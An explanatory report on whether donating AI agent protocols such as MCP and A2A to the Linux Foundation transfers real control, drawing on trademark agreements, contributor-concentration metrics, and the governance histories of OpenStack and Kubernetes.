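# Who controls AI agent protocols after they are donated to open-source foundations

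## What a foundation receives and what control of a protocol consists of

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions on someone's behalf, such as searching files, placing orders or running code. To do this, it has to connect to other software, and an agent protocol is a published set of rules for making those connections. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the Linux Foundation, the American non-profit that hosts Linux and hundreds of other open-source projects. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Both protocols are now part of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund inside the Linux Foundation that has its own board and is paid for by member companies.

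The companies described these donations as a move to neutral ground. It is less clear whether control of the protocols moved too. That depends on what a foundation receives and what counts as control.

### One order, two protocols

Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, explain the protocols with the example of a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. The manager's agent first checks the storeroom by calling a tool on the inventory system's MCP server, a small program that lists its tools and describes the input each one expects and the output it returns. The application that runs the agent controls the connection and its security.

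The manager's agent then needs a supplier, which has its own agent, and the two communicate through A2A. The supplier publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address that lists its agent's skills, supported protocol versions and login requirements. The manager's agent reads the card and opens a task, which gets its own identifier because it may run for a while. The supplier's agent can quote a price, suggest a substitute or pause to ask for authorisation. The restaurant can't see how the supplier's agent arrives at its quote.

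The A2A project recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents, but its developers accept that a simple A2A skill could also appear as an MCP resource. The border between the two protocols is therefore a matter of judgement, and somebody has to decide where it lies.

### Why writing the rules pays

Nobody has to use MCP or A2A, but people adopt them because each new user makes the protocol more useful to others. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares agent protocols with internet protocols and finds that in both, whoever defines the specification can steer everyone who depends on it without having formal authority over them.

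The plainest form of this power is deciding which features exist. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) give an example from Google's Chrome browser. Ad blockers used to inspect each request a web page made and cancel those they recognised as advertising. In 2019 Google announced a new interface for browser extensions, which requires blockers to give the browser their rules in advance and limits the number of rules. Google did not ban ad blockers, and it gave security and speed as its reasons for the change. Both reasons had some merit, since the old interface gave malicious extensions the same broad access. Developers still argue about how much the change weakened ad blocking, but the company that made the decision also sells advertising.

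Permissions and logins probably matter as much. MCP's March 2025 version introduced optional logins, which relied on AI applications registering themselves with servers automatically. This left the difficult part to whoever ran the server, often a developer without the expertise. Bucknall and colleagues cite a test of real MCP servers with logins in which 96.6 per cent had a flaw in this step. Some of the flaws let attackers intercept authorisation codes. In November 2025 the maintainers (the people allowed to accept changes) moved to another method, but they kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would keep working.

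A sharper dispute arose in April 2026, four months after Anthropic donated MCP. The security company OX Security disclosed that MCP's official software kits pass a launch command from a configuration file to the operating system without checking it. One proposed fix would have let applications start only verified servers, but it would also have stopped every existing server launched this way from starting. Anthropic replied that MCP's design assumes a trustworthy configuration, so whoever builds the application is responsible for safeguards. That may be sound engineering, but it also meant that Anthropic decided who had to deal with the risk after it had given the protocol away.

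A company that writes a protocol for its own products also gets a head start, because the rules fit those products from the first day and competitors have to adapt afterwards. In the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) launch announcement, Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, recalled that MCP started as an internal project to solve a problem Anthropic's own teams had. This advantage fades as competitors adopt the protocol. OpenAI was supporting MCP by March 2025, within about four months of its release. But the advantage returns whenever a new feature starts out in one company's product.

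### What the contract transfers

In the Linux Foundation's *Project Contribution Agreement* (2022), a blank form, the donor assigns three kinds of property "in perpetuity": the project's trademarks, the accounts it relies on (especially those on GitHub, which hosts much open-source code) and the domain names that contain the trademark. The donor also transfers goodwill and the part of the business "to which the Trademarks pertain", which is usual wording in trademark transfers. The form lists no employees, products or copyrights. A signed agreement can differ from the form.

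A holding entity receives these assets. According to the project's governance page, MCP's full legal name is Model Context Protocol a Series of LF Projects, LLC. LF Projects is a Delaware company that the Linux Foundation uses for hosting, and a series is a compartment of that company that holds one project. In a message to a new project, SBOMit, Linux Foundation staff said that this arrangement gives a project a form of legal identity and that the manager who can act for the series is a foundation employee. The donor may keep using the project's name under the foundation's guidelines but should not put it in the name of a commercial product.

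KernelCI's *Technical Charter* (2026) shows how ownership is usually divided. KernelCI, which tests the Linux kernel, is also a series of LF Projects. LF Projects holds title to the trademarks, the project owns its accounts and domain names under a licence from LF Projects, and contributors keep the copyright in what they write. Domain ownership varies a little between projects. The Academy Software Foundation's *Project Websites*, which covers another group of Linux Foundation projects, requires the Linux Foundation itself to own the domains.

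MCP's contributors also keep their copyright, but this gives them little control over others. The project publishes its code and specification under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them, including for profit. Anthropic had made MCP open source a year before the donation, so a rival could already have copied both. But it could not have taken the name, the web address where developers look for the specification, or the repository from which existing software gets its updates. The Linux Foundation's *Trust Isn't Automatic in Open Source* argues that the name matters in practice because people who download a project want to know that they have the real one, and because a certification scheme fails if anybody can use the brand.

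Donation protects against one company taking a protocol away from its community. In a pitch to new projects, Linux Foundation staff (2023) called logos, domains and repositories "potential control points" and defined neutrality as an assurance that no one company can "take it away." The company behind the messaging system NATS later tried to take back the project it had donated. But a protocol's founding company still employs the engineers who designed it and know why its rules are as they are. It also keeps its products and their users.

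### Five sources of control

Control of a protocol therefore has several sources, and each calls for its own test.

| Source of control | Test |
|---|---|
| Legal assets | Who could stop an outsider from using the project's name, or lock the official repository? |
| Decision rights | Whose vote or veto, under the written rules, can pass a change, block it or rewrite the rules? |
| Employment of maintainers | Who pays the people allowed to accept changes, and could give them other work tomorrow? |
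| Writing of contributions | Whose employees wrote the changes that went in over the past year? |
| Products that implement the protocol | Whose refusal to build a change into its software would make the change pointless? |

A donation moves the legal assets and often comes with new decision rights. It leaves employment, contributions and products where they were.

Written rules can restrain a large employer. Under KernelCI's charter, two committee members who work for the same company share one vote, and the project must then hold an election to fill the spare seat. Rules can also give the foundation a say. For example, LF Projects must approve any change to KernelCI's charter or MCP's governance rules. But rules can't change who employs the maintainers. CHAOSS, a project that develops measures of the health of open-source communities, treats this as a separate question. Its *Practitioner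 Guide* recommends going through the governance documents by hand to see which companies employ the people in leadership roles, because a project can lose many of its maintainers at once if a company changes strategy. Dependence on one employer is also easy to miss. *Low-Maintenance Projects and Contributor Risk*, a page from the American research organisation MITRE, notes that a project with a long and varied list of contributors can still depend on one company if they all work there.

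Products get the least attention, perhaps because no charter mentions them. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) audits which companies use which protocols and lists MCP for Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek. Each of these companies can decline to implement a new feature. The audit also covers WebMCP, a related proposal that Google and Microsoft created together to let web pages offer tools to agents. Apple opposes WebMCP, so Safari won't support it until Apple changes its mind, whatever text Google and Microsoft approve.

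### Counting who writes the changes

The writing of contributions is the only part of control for which figures already exist. In a hypothetical protocol that accepted 1,000 changes last year, employees of company A might have written 600, employees of company B 200, and employees of companies C and D 100 each.

The simplest measure of concentration is the top share, here 60 per cent. The Herfindahl index includes every company by adding the squares of their shares. Here it is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42, on a scale where 1 means that one company wrote everything. Its reciprocal, about 2.4, is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration as these four. Economists often multiply the index by 10,000, which makes it 4,200. American merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study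 of supply chains. That study is about markets for goods, however, and there is no particular reason why the same threshold should mean anything in a code repository.

The remaining measure asks how many employers would have to leave before half the work went with them. CHAOSS's *Elephant Factor* is the standard version: the smallest number of companies whose employees made at least 50 per cent of the commits, a commit being one recorded change. In the invented case the answer is one. CHAOSS works through an example with eight companies and 2,475 commits, of which the largest company made 1,000 and the next 433. Together they pass the halfway mark of 1,237.5, so the factor is two. A low number means dependence on few companies. (The prose on the CHAOSS page has this backwards, but the arithmetic is clear.)

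These measures can disagree, and no index of shares fully captures how concentration relates to control. Suppose company A writes 51 per cent of the changes and one rival writes the other 49. The elephant factor is one and the Herfindahl index is 0.50. If forty-nine companies wrote 1 per cent each instead, the elephant factor would still be one but the index would drop to about 0.27, which looks healthier. Yet A would probably face less resistance, because none of the forty-nine could carry the work without it.

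Commit counts are also unreliable because one commit may fix a spelling mistake and another may replace the login system. They usually leave out reviewers, although a maintainer who rejects nine proposals and accepts the tenth has shaped the result more than the person who wrote it, and rejected proposals leave no commits. A few changed lines in a protocol's specification can matter more than thousands of commits to the supporting software, because only the specification binds everyone. A founding company wrote nearly everything before a donation, so a lifetime count will make it look dominant long after outsiders have started contributing.

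Contributors' employers can be hard to identify. Most tools guess the employer from an email address, but many people use a private address and others change jobs. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, another Linux Foundation body, employs a full-time contractor to maintain its records of employers, and CHAOSS still calls them good but not perfect. Unknown employers can change the Herfindahl index considerably. Suppose the last 100 changes in the invented protocol came from people whose employer nobody knows. If they are all independent, the index is about 0.41. If they all work for company A, A's share is 70 per cent and the index is 0.54. Reporting the index as a range would be more accurate.

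### The fork as a counterweight

MCP's open licence lets anyone who dislikes how the maintainers run the protocol copy the specification and develop it under another name, which programmers call a fork. Even the threat of this restrains whoever is in charge, because if most users switched to the fork, the old leaders would keep the trademark but have few users left.

A threat to fork is weaker when more people have to switch for the fork to work. Ad blockers rely on shared lists of rules about what to block, and Gamba and colleagues describe how anyone who disagreed with the maintainers of EasyList, the main list, could copy it and maintain their own version. A user could switch to the copy without anyone else's agreement. But an application that uses a forked version of MCP can't connect to servers until they support the fork, and people who run servers have no reason to support it until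 applications do. By February 2026 there were more than 70,000 potential MCP servers.

The history of the internet suggests that a widely used protocol is hard to displace. In the 1980s the European Community, the national telephone administrations and IBM backed a rival to TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols, but TCP/IP had the users. By the early 1990s many of the committees writing the rival standard were organising their work by email that ran over TCP/IP. IPv6, the official successor to the internet's addressing system, became a standard in 1998 and still serves only about half of internet users. Both were replacements, and a fork would have it easier at first because it could start out compatible with the original. But it would lose that compatibility once it changed something important, and people fork in order to make such changes.

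A credible fork of an agent protocol would need at least one widely used AI application that commits to it, enough servers to make switching worthwhile, and experienced maintainers whose employers will pay for the work. It would also need a new name, since the foundation keeps the old one. A few large AI companies could meet these conditions, but a group of independent developers almost certainly could not. The right to fork therefore protects large companies from one another much better than it protects anyone else, and even large companies may not think it worth using. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, IBM's own agent-to-agent protocol merged into A2A in August 2025 instead of competing with it.

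### Two meanings of "neutral"

The founders rely heavily on the word "neutral". The AAIF launched as "a neutral, open foundation". The Model Context Protocol (2025) maintainers announced that the donation would ensure "vendor-neutrality and long-term independence", and Anthropic praised the Linux Foundation's record of "maintaining vendor neutrality". "Neutral" can mean that no single company decides, or that the people who decide have no product that gains from the decision. Readers hear both meanings, but the evidence usually supports only the first.

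*Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), a comparison of protocol governance, reports that company representatives fill all eight seats on A2A's technical steering committee, so no company controls the committee alone, but every member has an employer with an interest in its decisions. Most of the AAIF's board seats also belong to companies that sell AI products or build on them. Rivals can check a founding company when their interests conflict. Microsoft, for example, would probably resist a rule that works well only with Claude. That check disappears when the companies' interests align, as they might if a rule made users responsible for a security flaw.

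Online advertising offers a precedent. In 2017 the Coalition for Better Ads, whose founders included Google, advertising trade associations and publishers, issued standards for which advertisements were unacceptable. From 2019 Chrome enforced them for all its users. Gamba and colleagues point out that the coalition gave no formal place to consumer groups or to the volunteers who maintained the ad-blocking lists. They add that the AAIF also gives no formal standing to user organisations or public-interest groups.

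Disinterested people would not necessarily write better protocols. The rival that lost to TCP/IP came out of formal committees with national delegations. They tried to specify everything before working versions existed, and the result was so complicated that different implementations struggled to work together. The people who built TCP/IP tested it as they went. Builders know things that outsiders do not, and they turn up to meetings. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which looks after most internet protocols, aims for something in between. It has no company members, and a lottery among regular participants picks the ten people who appoint its leaders. Companies still pay staff to take part, and between 2010 and 2019 the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32 to 42 per cent of the draft standards. Neutrality in the strong sense is rare, and it may reduce competence.

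### A scholarly yardstick

A more exact standard predates all of these protocols. Between 2000 and 2002, the management scholar Siobhán O'Mahony interviewed more than 80 people in four established communities (Apache, Debian, GNOME and the Linux Standards Base). In *The governance of open source initiatives*, O'Mahony (2007) used their answers to identify five features of a project that its community really manages.

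Independence means that the project does not depend on one organisation's resources and that a person's authority in it does not come from their position at work. Developers in these communities who changed jobs kept the same rights in the project. GNOME went further and required someone to step down if employees of one firm won a majority on its board. Pluralism means that several approaches can compete and no dominant group forms; frequent changes of leader are one sign of this. Representation means that members can choose leaders and hold them to account. In Debian, for example, any member can propose a vote to recall the leader. Decentralised decision-making means that members hold some decision rights, including rights over the trademark. Autonomous participation means that newcomers can work on what interests them, on their own terms.

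The criteria describe what participants in four volunteer-founded projects valued, so a project founded by companies could miss some of them and still be well run. They also leave out products, an omission that matters more for a protocol than for software that people can simply install. Even so, meeting them requires more than a transfer of trademarks, and more than most companies have been willing to give. Of twelve company-founded open-source projects that O'Mahony and Joel West had studied, most worked in public, but only two let the wider community decide when to release a new version.

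## OpenStack: Rackspace's project under a foundation

OpenStack is a collection of open-source programs for running a cloud, which shares a data centre's computers, storage and network connections among many users. Rackspace, an American web-hosting company, and NASA started it in July 2010. Two years later Rackspace gave the project to a new foundation. The project's later history is unusually well documented, largely because Yuxia Zhang, a software engineering researcher in Beijing, has led a series of studies of which companies write which parts of OpenStack.

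### How Rackspace let go

At first Rackspace managed the community and owned the name. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenStack Foundation Officially Launches with Corporate, Financial Backing* (2012), the project's more prominent members complained that Rackspace had too much influence. In October 2011 OpenStack (2011) announced that Rackspace intended to form a foundation in 2012 to govern the project and own the trademark. eWeek's *Rackspace Spins Off OpenStack Cloud Computing Project to New Foundation* (2011) reported that the foundation would also receive the copyrights, which the Linux Foundation's contribution form does not require donors to transfer. Jonathan Bryce, who came from Rackspace and became the foundation's executive director, promised an "independent, vendor-neutral home" in CRN's *Rackspace To Give OpenStack Cloud Trademark, Control To Newly-Formed Foundation*.

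The companies that planned to pay for membership formed a committee in April 2012, drafted the bylaws, and published them for comment. In July, 5,000 individuals and eighteen companies ratified the bylaws by signing up as members, so the only way to vote against them was not to join. According to the OpenStack Foundation's *OpenStack Launches as Independent Foundation* (2012), the foundation opened in September with more than $10 million in promised funding. Rackspace transferred the trademark after the first board meeting.

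### Who got the votes

The bylaws divided the board's seats equally among Platinum, Gold and individual members. Each Platinum member, the most senior class of company member, appointed one director. The Gold members, a second class of companies, jointly chose their third of the board, and individual members, who joined free of charge, elected theirs. The eight initial Platinum members were AT&T, Canonical, HP, IBM, Nebula, Rackspace, Red Hat and SUSE, so the board had 24 directors. Carrez (2012), in *OpenStack Foundation Bylaws first draft published*, thought that this "sounds a bit huge" but saw no way round it. Rackspace, which had owned the project outright, now appointed one of the 24 directors.

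Individual members could work for a company that already had a seat, so the bylaws also needed a limit on directors from one employer. A later version, from when the foundation used the name OpenInfra Foundation (short for Open Infrastructure), sets the limit at three. Contractors count towards it if the company has paid them more than $60,000 in the past year. If an individual candidate would be a company's fourth director, the seat goes to the next candidate whose election would not break the limit. Two thirds of the other directors can waive the limit. Without a waiver, one company could hold at most an eighth of the votes on a board of 24.

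A separate, fully elected Technical Committee, which included the leaders of each core project, took charge of the software's direction. The board kept control of the money, the staff and the trademark. This was a generous transfer compared with most of the company-founded projects that O'Mahony and West studied. But the paying companies still appointed or chose two thirds of the board, and nothing required the elected third to be independent of them.

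The OpenInfra Foundation moved into the Linux Foundation in 2025. It is now what the Linux Foundation calls a directed fund, as is the Agentic AI Foundation. Its current charter keeps the three equal groups and normally allows one company no more than three representatives. The trademarks must now belong to the Linux Foundation or its holding company, LF Projects, and the Linux Foundation has final authority over how the fund uses its money. OpenStack's early outline of the foundation's structure required a vote of the members to change the bylaws. Two thirds of the board can now amend the charter if the Linux Foundation approves, and ordinary members have no vote on changes.

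Rackspace has no reserved place in the foundation. In October 2024, the foundation announced that Rackspace had become its "newest Platinum Member" and had appointed a director (Price, 2024). Rackspace was one of the original eight Platinum Members, so it must have given up that status at some point and then paid to get it back, as any other company would have to.

### Who took Rackspace's place

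Seventeen organisations worked on OpenStack's first release in 2010. By the fifth release, Essex, in April 2012, outside companies were doing substantial work, and Red Hat, a Linux vendor, ranked third in contributions. Sonatype's *Is analyzing open source projects by contributors a valid metric?* (2012) discusses a count of Essex changes by employer. It notes that one or two companies usually dominate such counts and that the mix of companies alone can't show whether a project is healthy.

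The sixth release, Folsom, came out days after the foundation opened. It had 65 per cent more contributors than Essex, according to OpenStack (2012). They did nearly all of that work before the transfer, so the foundation can't have caused the growth, although the promise of one may have helped. The companies that joined Rackspace included HP, IBM, Red Hat, Canonical, VMware, Intel and Mirantis, a start-up that sold only OpenStack services. *How do Software Ecosystems Co-Evolve?* (2018) notes that Mirantis soon marketed itself as the leading organisation behind the project.

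Some of the change happened when people moved jobs. *How Do Companies Collaborate in Open Source Ecosystems?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) gives the employment record of one developer, Monty Taylor, who worked on OpenStack for Rackspace until November 2011, then for HP, for IBM from 2015 and for Red Hat from 2016. OpenStack kept a developer whom Rackspace had lost, which is close to what O'Mahony meant by independence.

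Within a few years, no company wrote close to a majority of OpenStack's commits. Jesús González-Barahona, who studies open-source development, told Datamation that more than 50 companies contributed every month and that the project's elephant factor was six, meaning the top five companies together wrote less than half of the commits. Whatever Rackspace's exact share was by then, it could not have sustained the project alone or blocked it through the volume of its work.

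Rivals also worked together closely. Teixeira, Robles and González-Barahona (2015), in *Lessons learned from applying social network analysis*, mapped who worked with whom over more than four years of changes to Nova, the central component, which controls the cloud's computers. Contrary to their expectation, developers did not work mostly with colleagues from their own firm. Firms that made money from OpenStack in the same way collaborated more than firms that did not, except for the three that rented out public clouds (HP, Rackspace and Canonical). In Nova at least, rivals seem to have acted as a check on each other.

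### One company per repository

OpenStack, however, keeps its code in hundreds of repositories, each with its own history and often its own small group of developers. In *Corporate dominance in open source ecosystems*, Zhang, Stol and colleagues (2022) applied a measure of dominance from economics to successive releases of each repository. They found that a single company had dominated in more than 73 per cent of repositories. In any given release, about a quarter of the participating companies dominated at least one repository.

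A companion article, *Commercial Participation in OpenStack* (Zhang, He and Zhou, 2022), uses a simpler definition, counting a project as dominated when one company contributes more than half of its commits. By that test, about 70 per cent of projects in each release were dominated, so the larger study's figure isn't just the sum of brief episodes of domination.

Both findings can be true at once. Suppose a project has twelve repositories of equal size, each written entirely by a different company. Six companies then account for half the work, so the project's elephant factor is six, the same as OpenStack's. Its Herfindahl index, the sum of squared shares, is 0.08, which looks very healthy. But each repository has an elephant factor of one and an index of 1, and would lose all its developers if one company left. The project-wide figures can't reveal this because they combine the companies'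 shares without regard to which repository each company works on.

OpenStack is not that extreme. Its repositories vary enormously in size and importance, so 73 per cent of repositories is not 73 per cent of the code. In an earlier study, 200 of 538 repositories were tools for installing OpenStack, and some of the others connect it to one vendor's equipment. It matters much less if one company dominates a plug-in than if it dominates Nova. For an agent protocol, too, the important question is where the concentration lies. A protocol's specification accounts for few commits compared with its supporting software, so one company could write nearly all of the specification while the project's overall figures looked diverse.

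### Five ways to dominate a project

Zhang and Stol sort domination into five patterns by how a company's share of the work changes over time. The table illustrates the patterns with invented commit counts over three releases.

| Pattern | Company's commits out of all commits |
|---|---|
| Early incubation | 90 of 100, then 60 of 150, then 40 of 200 |
| Full-time hosting | 95 of 100, then 90 of 95, then 100 of 100 |
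| Growing domination | 40 of 200, then 90 of 200, then 150 of 200 |
| Occasional domination | 30 of 100, then 60 of 100, then 35 of 100 |
| Last remaining | 40 of 200, then 40 of 90, then 40 of 40 |

A donor would hope for early incubation, in which the founder does most of the work at the start and others gradually take over. The case of Linbit, a storage company, looks like full-time hosting. Linbit founded drbd-devstack, which helps install its own storage system for use with OpenStack, and was the project's only contributor over the following six releases.

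"Growing domination" and "last remaining" are easy to confuse. In "growing domination", the company nearly quadruples its work and may be crowding others out. In "last remaining", it does the same work as before while everyone else leaves, so its share rises from a fifth to the whole, and a chart of shares would look much like a takeover.

### Domination and survival

The study also found a statistically significant link between domination and a lower probability that a project survives. It used survival analysis, a method from medicine that relates the features of patients, or here of projects, to how long they last. The method can include those still alive when the data end.

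Domination by one company may cause a project to fail. Zhang, He and Zhou surveyed OpenStack developers, and 18 of the 34 who replied thought that such domination reduces the number of others involved. One respondent said that smaller participants worry that they are "free labor to the main sponsor". If others stay away for that reason, the project has nobody to continue the work when the sponsor leaves.

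But the same correlation would appear if causation ran the other way. A project that is becoming obsolete loses contributors, and the last company still using it then dominates by default. This is the "last remaining" pattern. A third factor could also produce both results. For example, a plug-in for one vendor's hardware attracts only that vendor's engineers and dies when the vendor drops the product, and it would have died even if three companies had written it. The best test would compare projects whose dominant company left for reasons unrelated to the project, such as bankruptcy, with similar projects whose dominant company stayed.

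The finding is still useful as a warning, since a symptom can predict trouble without causing it. Zhang, He and Zhou suggest that a community should examine any project where one company passes 50 per cent, decide whether the project matters, and recruit other companies if it does.

### Volunteers and leavers

Diversity of companies also seems to go with more volunteers. *Companies' Participation in OSS Development* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) studied the first 14 releases of OpenStack, an open-source software (OSS) project, from July 2010 to January 2017. The researchers removed commits by automated accounts, leaving 362,996. They then merged the different names and addresses that one person may use and identified each developer's employer at the time of each commit.

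Companies accounted for about 90 per cent of commits and 80 per cent of developers, and about a tenth of the companies did 80 per cent of the companies' work. The researchers sorted companies by their business reasons for taking part, such as selling complete clouds or only using OpenStack in-house, and found that projects with a wider mix of reasons had more volunteers. This too is a correlation, and a popular project would probably attract both more volunteers and companies with more varied reasons.

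*Turnover of Companies in OpenStack* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) followed companies over 18 releases and found that about 12 per cent of those in each release had left by the next. If that rate held steady, half of any group would be gone after five or six releases, which is less than three years because OpenStack published a release every six months. In the later releases, more companies left than joined. The companies that left had contributed less intensively than those that stayed, but to a similar range of repositories.

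The researchers also asked developers why their companies had left. The most common reasons were that the company had achieved its goal or had failed to, and neither had to do with governance. A developer from Aeode said its "commercial efforts to make a public cloud were ultimately unsuccessful". *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) adds that a company can withdraw suddenly and leave its code without anyone to maintain it, whereas individuals tend to leave gradually.

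OpenStack as a whole has shrunk. Zhang, He and Zhou counted 222 companies contributing to the 14th release and 86 to the 24th, about five years later. They suspect that domination by single companies is partly responsible, and accept that there were also technical reasons. Competition in the cloud market probably mattered more than either. *Cooperation among competitors in the open-source arena* (Teixeira, Mian and Hytti, 2016) describes a cloud business that Amazon, Google and Microsoft already dominated. A company that gives up competing with them has little reason to keep paying developers to work on OpenStack.

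Most of this evidence comes from one group of researchers, who reuse the same commit history and similar methods for matching developers to employers. A systematic mistake in identifying employers would therefore affect several of the results, but the gap between the whole and its parts is probably too large for that to explain it. Minghui Zhou, a co-author on nearly all the OpenStack studies, and Zhang also helped write the main survey of the field, *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which covered 92 papers.

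### Nobody else wanted the work

Many of the dominated repositories may have had no other potential maintainers. Linbit's competitors had no reason to maintain Linbit's plug-in, and OpenStack users who did not buy from Linbit lost nothing by ignoring it. Zhang, He and Zhou say that such projects serve as little more than "an open code archive" and miss the benefits of open development. That seems harsh for a plug-in, since the project probably would not have existed without the one company.

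A dominant company may also get more done. Zhang and her co-authors presented early results from four core projects (Nova, Swift, Neutron and Glance) to developers in *A Questionnaire about the Impact of Company's Domination on FLOSS Community*, which they sent to the OpenStack mailing list (FLOSS is another name for open-source software). When the largest company's share rose, fewer other companies stayed, but the average contributor made more commits and the quality of problem reports improved. One possible reason they gave was that a dominant company can supply a whole team to review changes. However, commits per contributor may have risen partly because occasional contributors left, which raises the average even if nobody does more work.

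The withdrawal study also supports this view. Companies that contributed more intensively were more likely to stay, so the company doing most of the work may be the least likely to leave, but its departure does the most damage. In OpenStack's seventh release, the first developed entirely under the foundation, Rackspace launched a project called quark for large-scale networking. It withdrew from quark in the 15th release, and the project has been inactive since. By then Rackspace could not have taken back the trademark or outvoted the board, and the open licence allowed anyone to continue quark, but nobody did.

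## Kubernetes: Google's project under the Cloud Native Computing Foundation

OpenStack shrank as companies gave up competing with the largest clouds, but Kubernetes kept growing, and Google's main competitors now earn money from it. Kubernetes manages containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. It spreads them over many machines, adds copies when traffic rises and replaces any that fail. Google released it as open source in 2014 and promised it to a foundation a year later.

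### The handover

Google announced Kubernetes 1.0 on 21 July 2015, and a plan to form the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) with the Linux Foundation and a group of companies. Google's *Kubernetes V1 Released* (2015) reported that more than 400 people had contributed to the release. TechCrunch's *As Kubernetes hits 1.0, Google donates technology* (2015) reported that Google was "ceding control" and listed 21 partners, including IBM, Intel, Red Hat and VMware.

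Amazon and Microsoft, Google's main rivals in cloud computing, were missing from the announcement. Business Insider's *Google spearheads an industry group to help developers build web apps* noted that, because of their absence, the announcement could be read as promotion for Google's own cloud. Alex Polvi, who ran the container company CoreOS, saw the handover as a show of good faith. The foundation accepted Kubernetes as its first project in March 2016.

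The CNCF's Governing Board controls the foundation's budget, and the largest paying members each appoint a director to it. Kubernetes contributors elect a separate steering committee. The two bodies barely overlap, though Kubernetes may fill one of the board's two developer seats with a current or former steering committee member. The committee has to ask the foundation for money for a security audit or a contributors' meeting. A company that buys a CNCF membership therefore gets a say over the money but no vote on the steering committee.

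### Twenty months without written rules

Kubernetes had no steering committee when Google gave the project away. In March 2017 about twenty contributors met to discuss how to govern it, because a survey had found that most community members were unsure how the project made decisions. Burns (2017), in *Innaugural Kubernetes Governance meeting*, reported that the group chose five people to write the rules. One of them was Brendan Burns, a co-creator of Kubernetes who had by then left Google for Microsoft.

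Jason Singer DuMars, who had run the meeting, explained that people were sensitive about "a Google-dominated process" and had made sure that no employer dominated the five. Quinton Hoole, a contributor who had also worked at Google, was not reassured. Attendees had picked the five from the project's eight top-level approvers, who could accept changes anywhere in the code. Seven of the eight worked at Google or had done so. Of the five, only Clayton Coleman of Red Hat had never worked there. Another Red Hat employee objected that the five would ratify their own document without the consent of the groups it would govern.

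Tim Hockin of Google proposed adding two people to the group setting up the committee, and seven people eventually served in that group. The newcomers were Sarah Novotny, then also at Google, and Brandon Philips of CoreOS. Three of the seven therefore worked for Google, a larger share than the committee's own rules would later permit.

Bob Wise, who had argued for wider corporate diversity even if it slowed progress, thanked the Google team in the same discussion because it is "very hard to release more control". That description seems fair. Google announced the donation in one day, but the rules that gave other people a vote came two years later, and Google staff helped write them.

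### The limit on one employer

The first election, in autumn 2017, had six open seats. Kubernetes' *2017 Voters Guide* (2017) already contained the committee's best-known rule, that no company may have more than a third of the members. The seven founding members stayed on until 2019, when the committee shrank to its permanent size of seven, all elected.

Steering Committee members serve two-year terms, and three or four seats come up each autumn. Nobody may serve more than two terms in a row or four in a lifetime. Voters must belong to the project's GitHub organisation and have made enough contributions in the past year. Kubernetes' *2026 Steering Committee Election* (2026) set the minimum at 50 for the latest election. Reviews and comments count as well as code, which partly answers the complaint that commit counts ignore reviewers. People whose work doesn't show up on GitHub can apply for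 an exception.

Anyone endorsed by three eligible voters from three different employers can run for election. Voters rank the candidates, and the winners are those most voters prefer in one-to-one comparisons. Employers may not campaign for their staff, and candidates may not use their company's brand.

A third of seven is 2.33, so two seats is the most that one company can hold. The election policy of Kubernetes covers three ways in which a company might end up with more:

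| What happens | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| An election gives a company too many seats | Its candidates with the fewest votes lose theirs |
| A job change or takeover does so between elections | Enough of its members must resign |
| Not enough of them will resign | All of them lose their seats, and the project holds a special election |

If members disagree about whether two firms count as one employer, as they might after a takeover, the members with no stake in the answer decide by majority vote. Earlier instructions were less strict about who has to leave, and Kubernetes' *2021 Voters Guide* (2021) let the affected colleagues agree among themselves.

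Under the committee's charter, a motion needs four votes regardless of attendance, so two members from the same company must persuade at least two others to pass anything. Removing a member takes six votes. A company with two seats can therefore block the removal of either of its members if both vote against it, because only five votes remain.

### How VMware reached the limit

The limit probably forced someone off the committee during its 2019–20 term. The company involved was VMware, which had not won any seats in an election.

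Kubernetes' *2018 Steering Committee Election Results* (2018) lists among the winners Davanum Srinivas, then at the Chinese technology company Huawei, and Tim St. Clair of Heptio, a start-up that two of Kubernetes' creators had founded. VMware then bought Heptio, and Srinivas took a job at VMware. Kubernetes' *2019 Steering Committee Election Results* (2019) lists both men as VMware employees. VMware, Google and Red Hat each had two of the seven seats, and the last went to Nikhita Raghunath of Loodse, a small German company.

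Raghunath then moved to VMware. Unless St. Clair had already stepped down, this gave VMware three of the seven seats, or 43 per cent. St. Clair left before the term ended, and Lachlan Evenson of Microsoft joined. Kubernetes' slides for a question session during that term list Evenson but not St. Clair. Kubernetes' *Announcing the 2020 Steering Committee Election Results* (2020) shows VMware back at two seats, held by Srinivas and Raghunath. St. Clair may have left for other reasons, but the policy prescribes this outcome.

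A limit that applied only on election day would have missed this, because all three people won their seats while working for other employers. VMware then hired two of them and bought the third's employer. This is ordinary in an industry where a few large companies recruit from the same small pool of experts, and AI fits that description at least as well.

Google nearly exceeded the limit in the same year. Paris Pittman was a Google employee when elected in 2019 but had moved to Apple by October 2020, when two other Google employees won seats. If Pittman had stayed at Google, the company would have had three members, and one of the two winners would not have received a seat.

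### Google's seats since 2019

The lists of members that Kubernetes publishes after its elections show the employers spreading out slowly.

| Committee after the election of | Google's seats, out of seven | Companies with two seats | Employers represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | Google, Red Hat, VMware | 4 |
| 2020 | 2 | Google, Red Hat, VMware | 4 |
| 2021 | 2 | Google, VMware | 5 |
| 2023 | 2 | Google | 6 |
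| 2026 | 1 | none | 7 |

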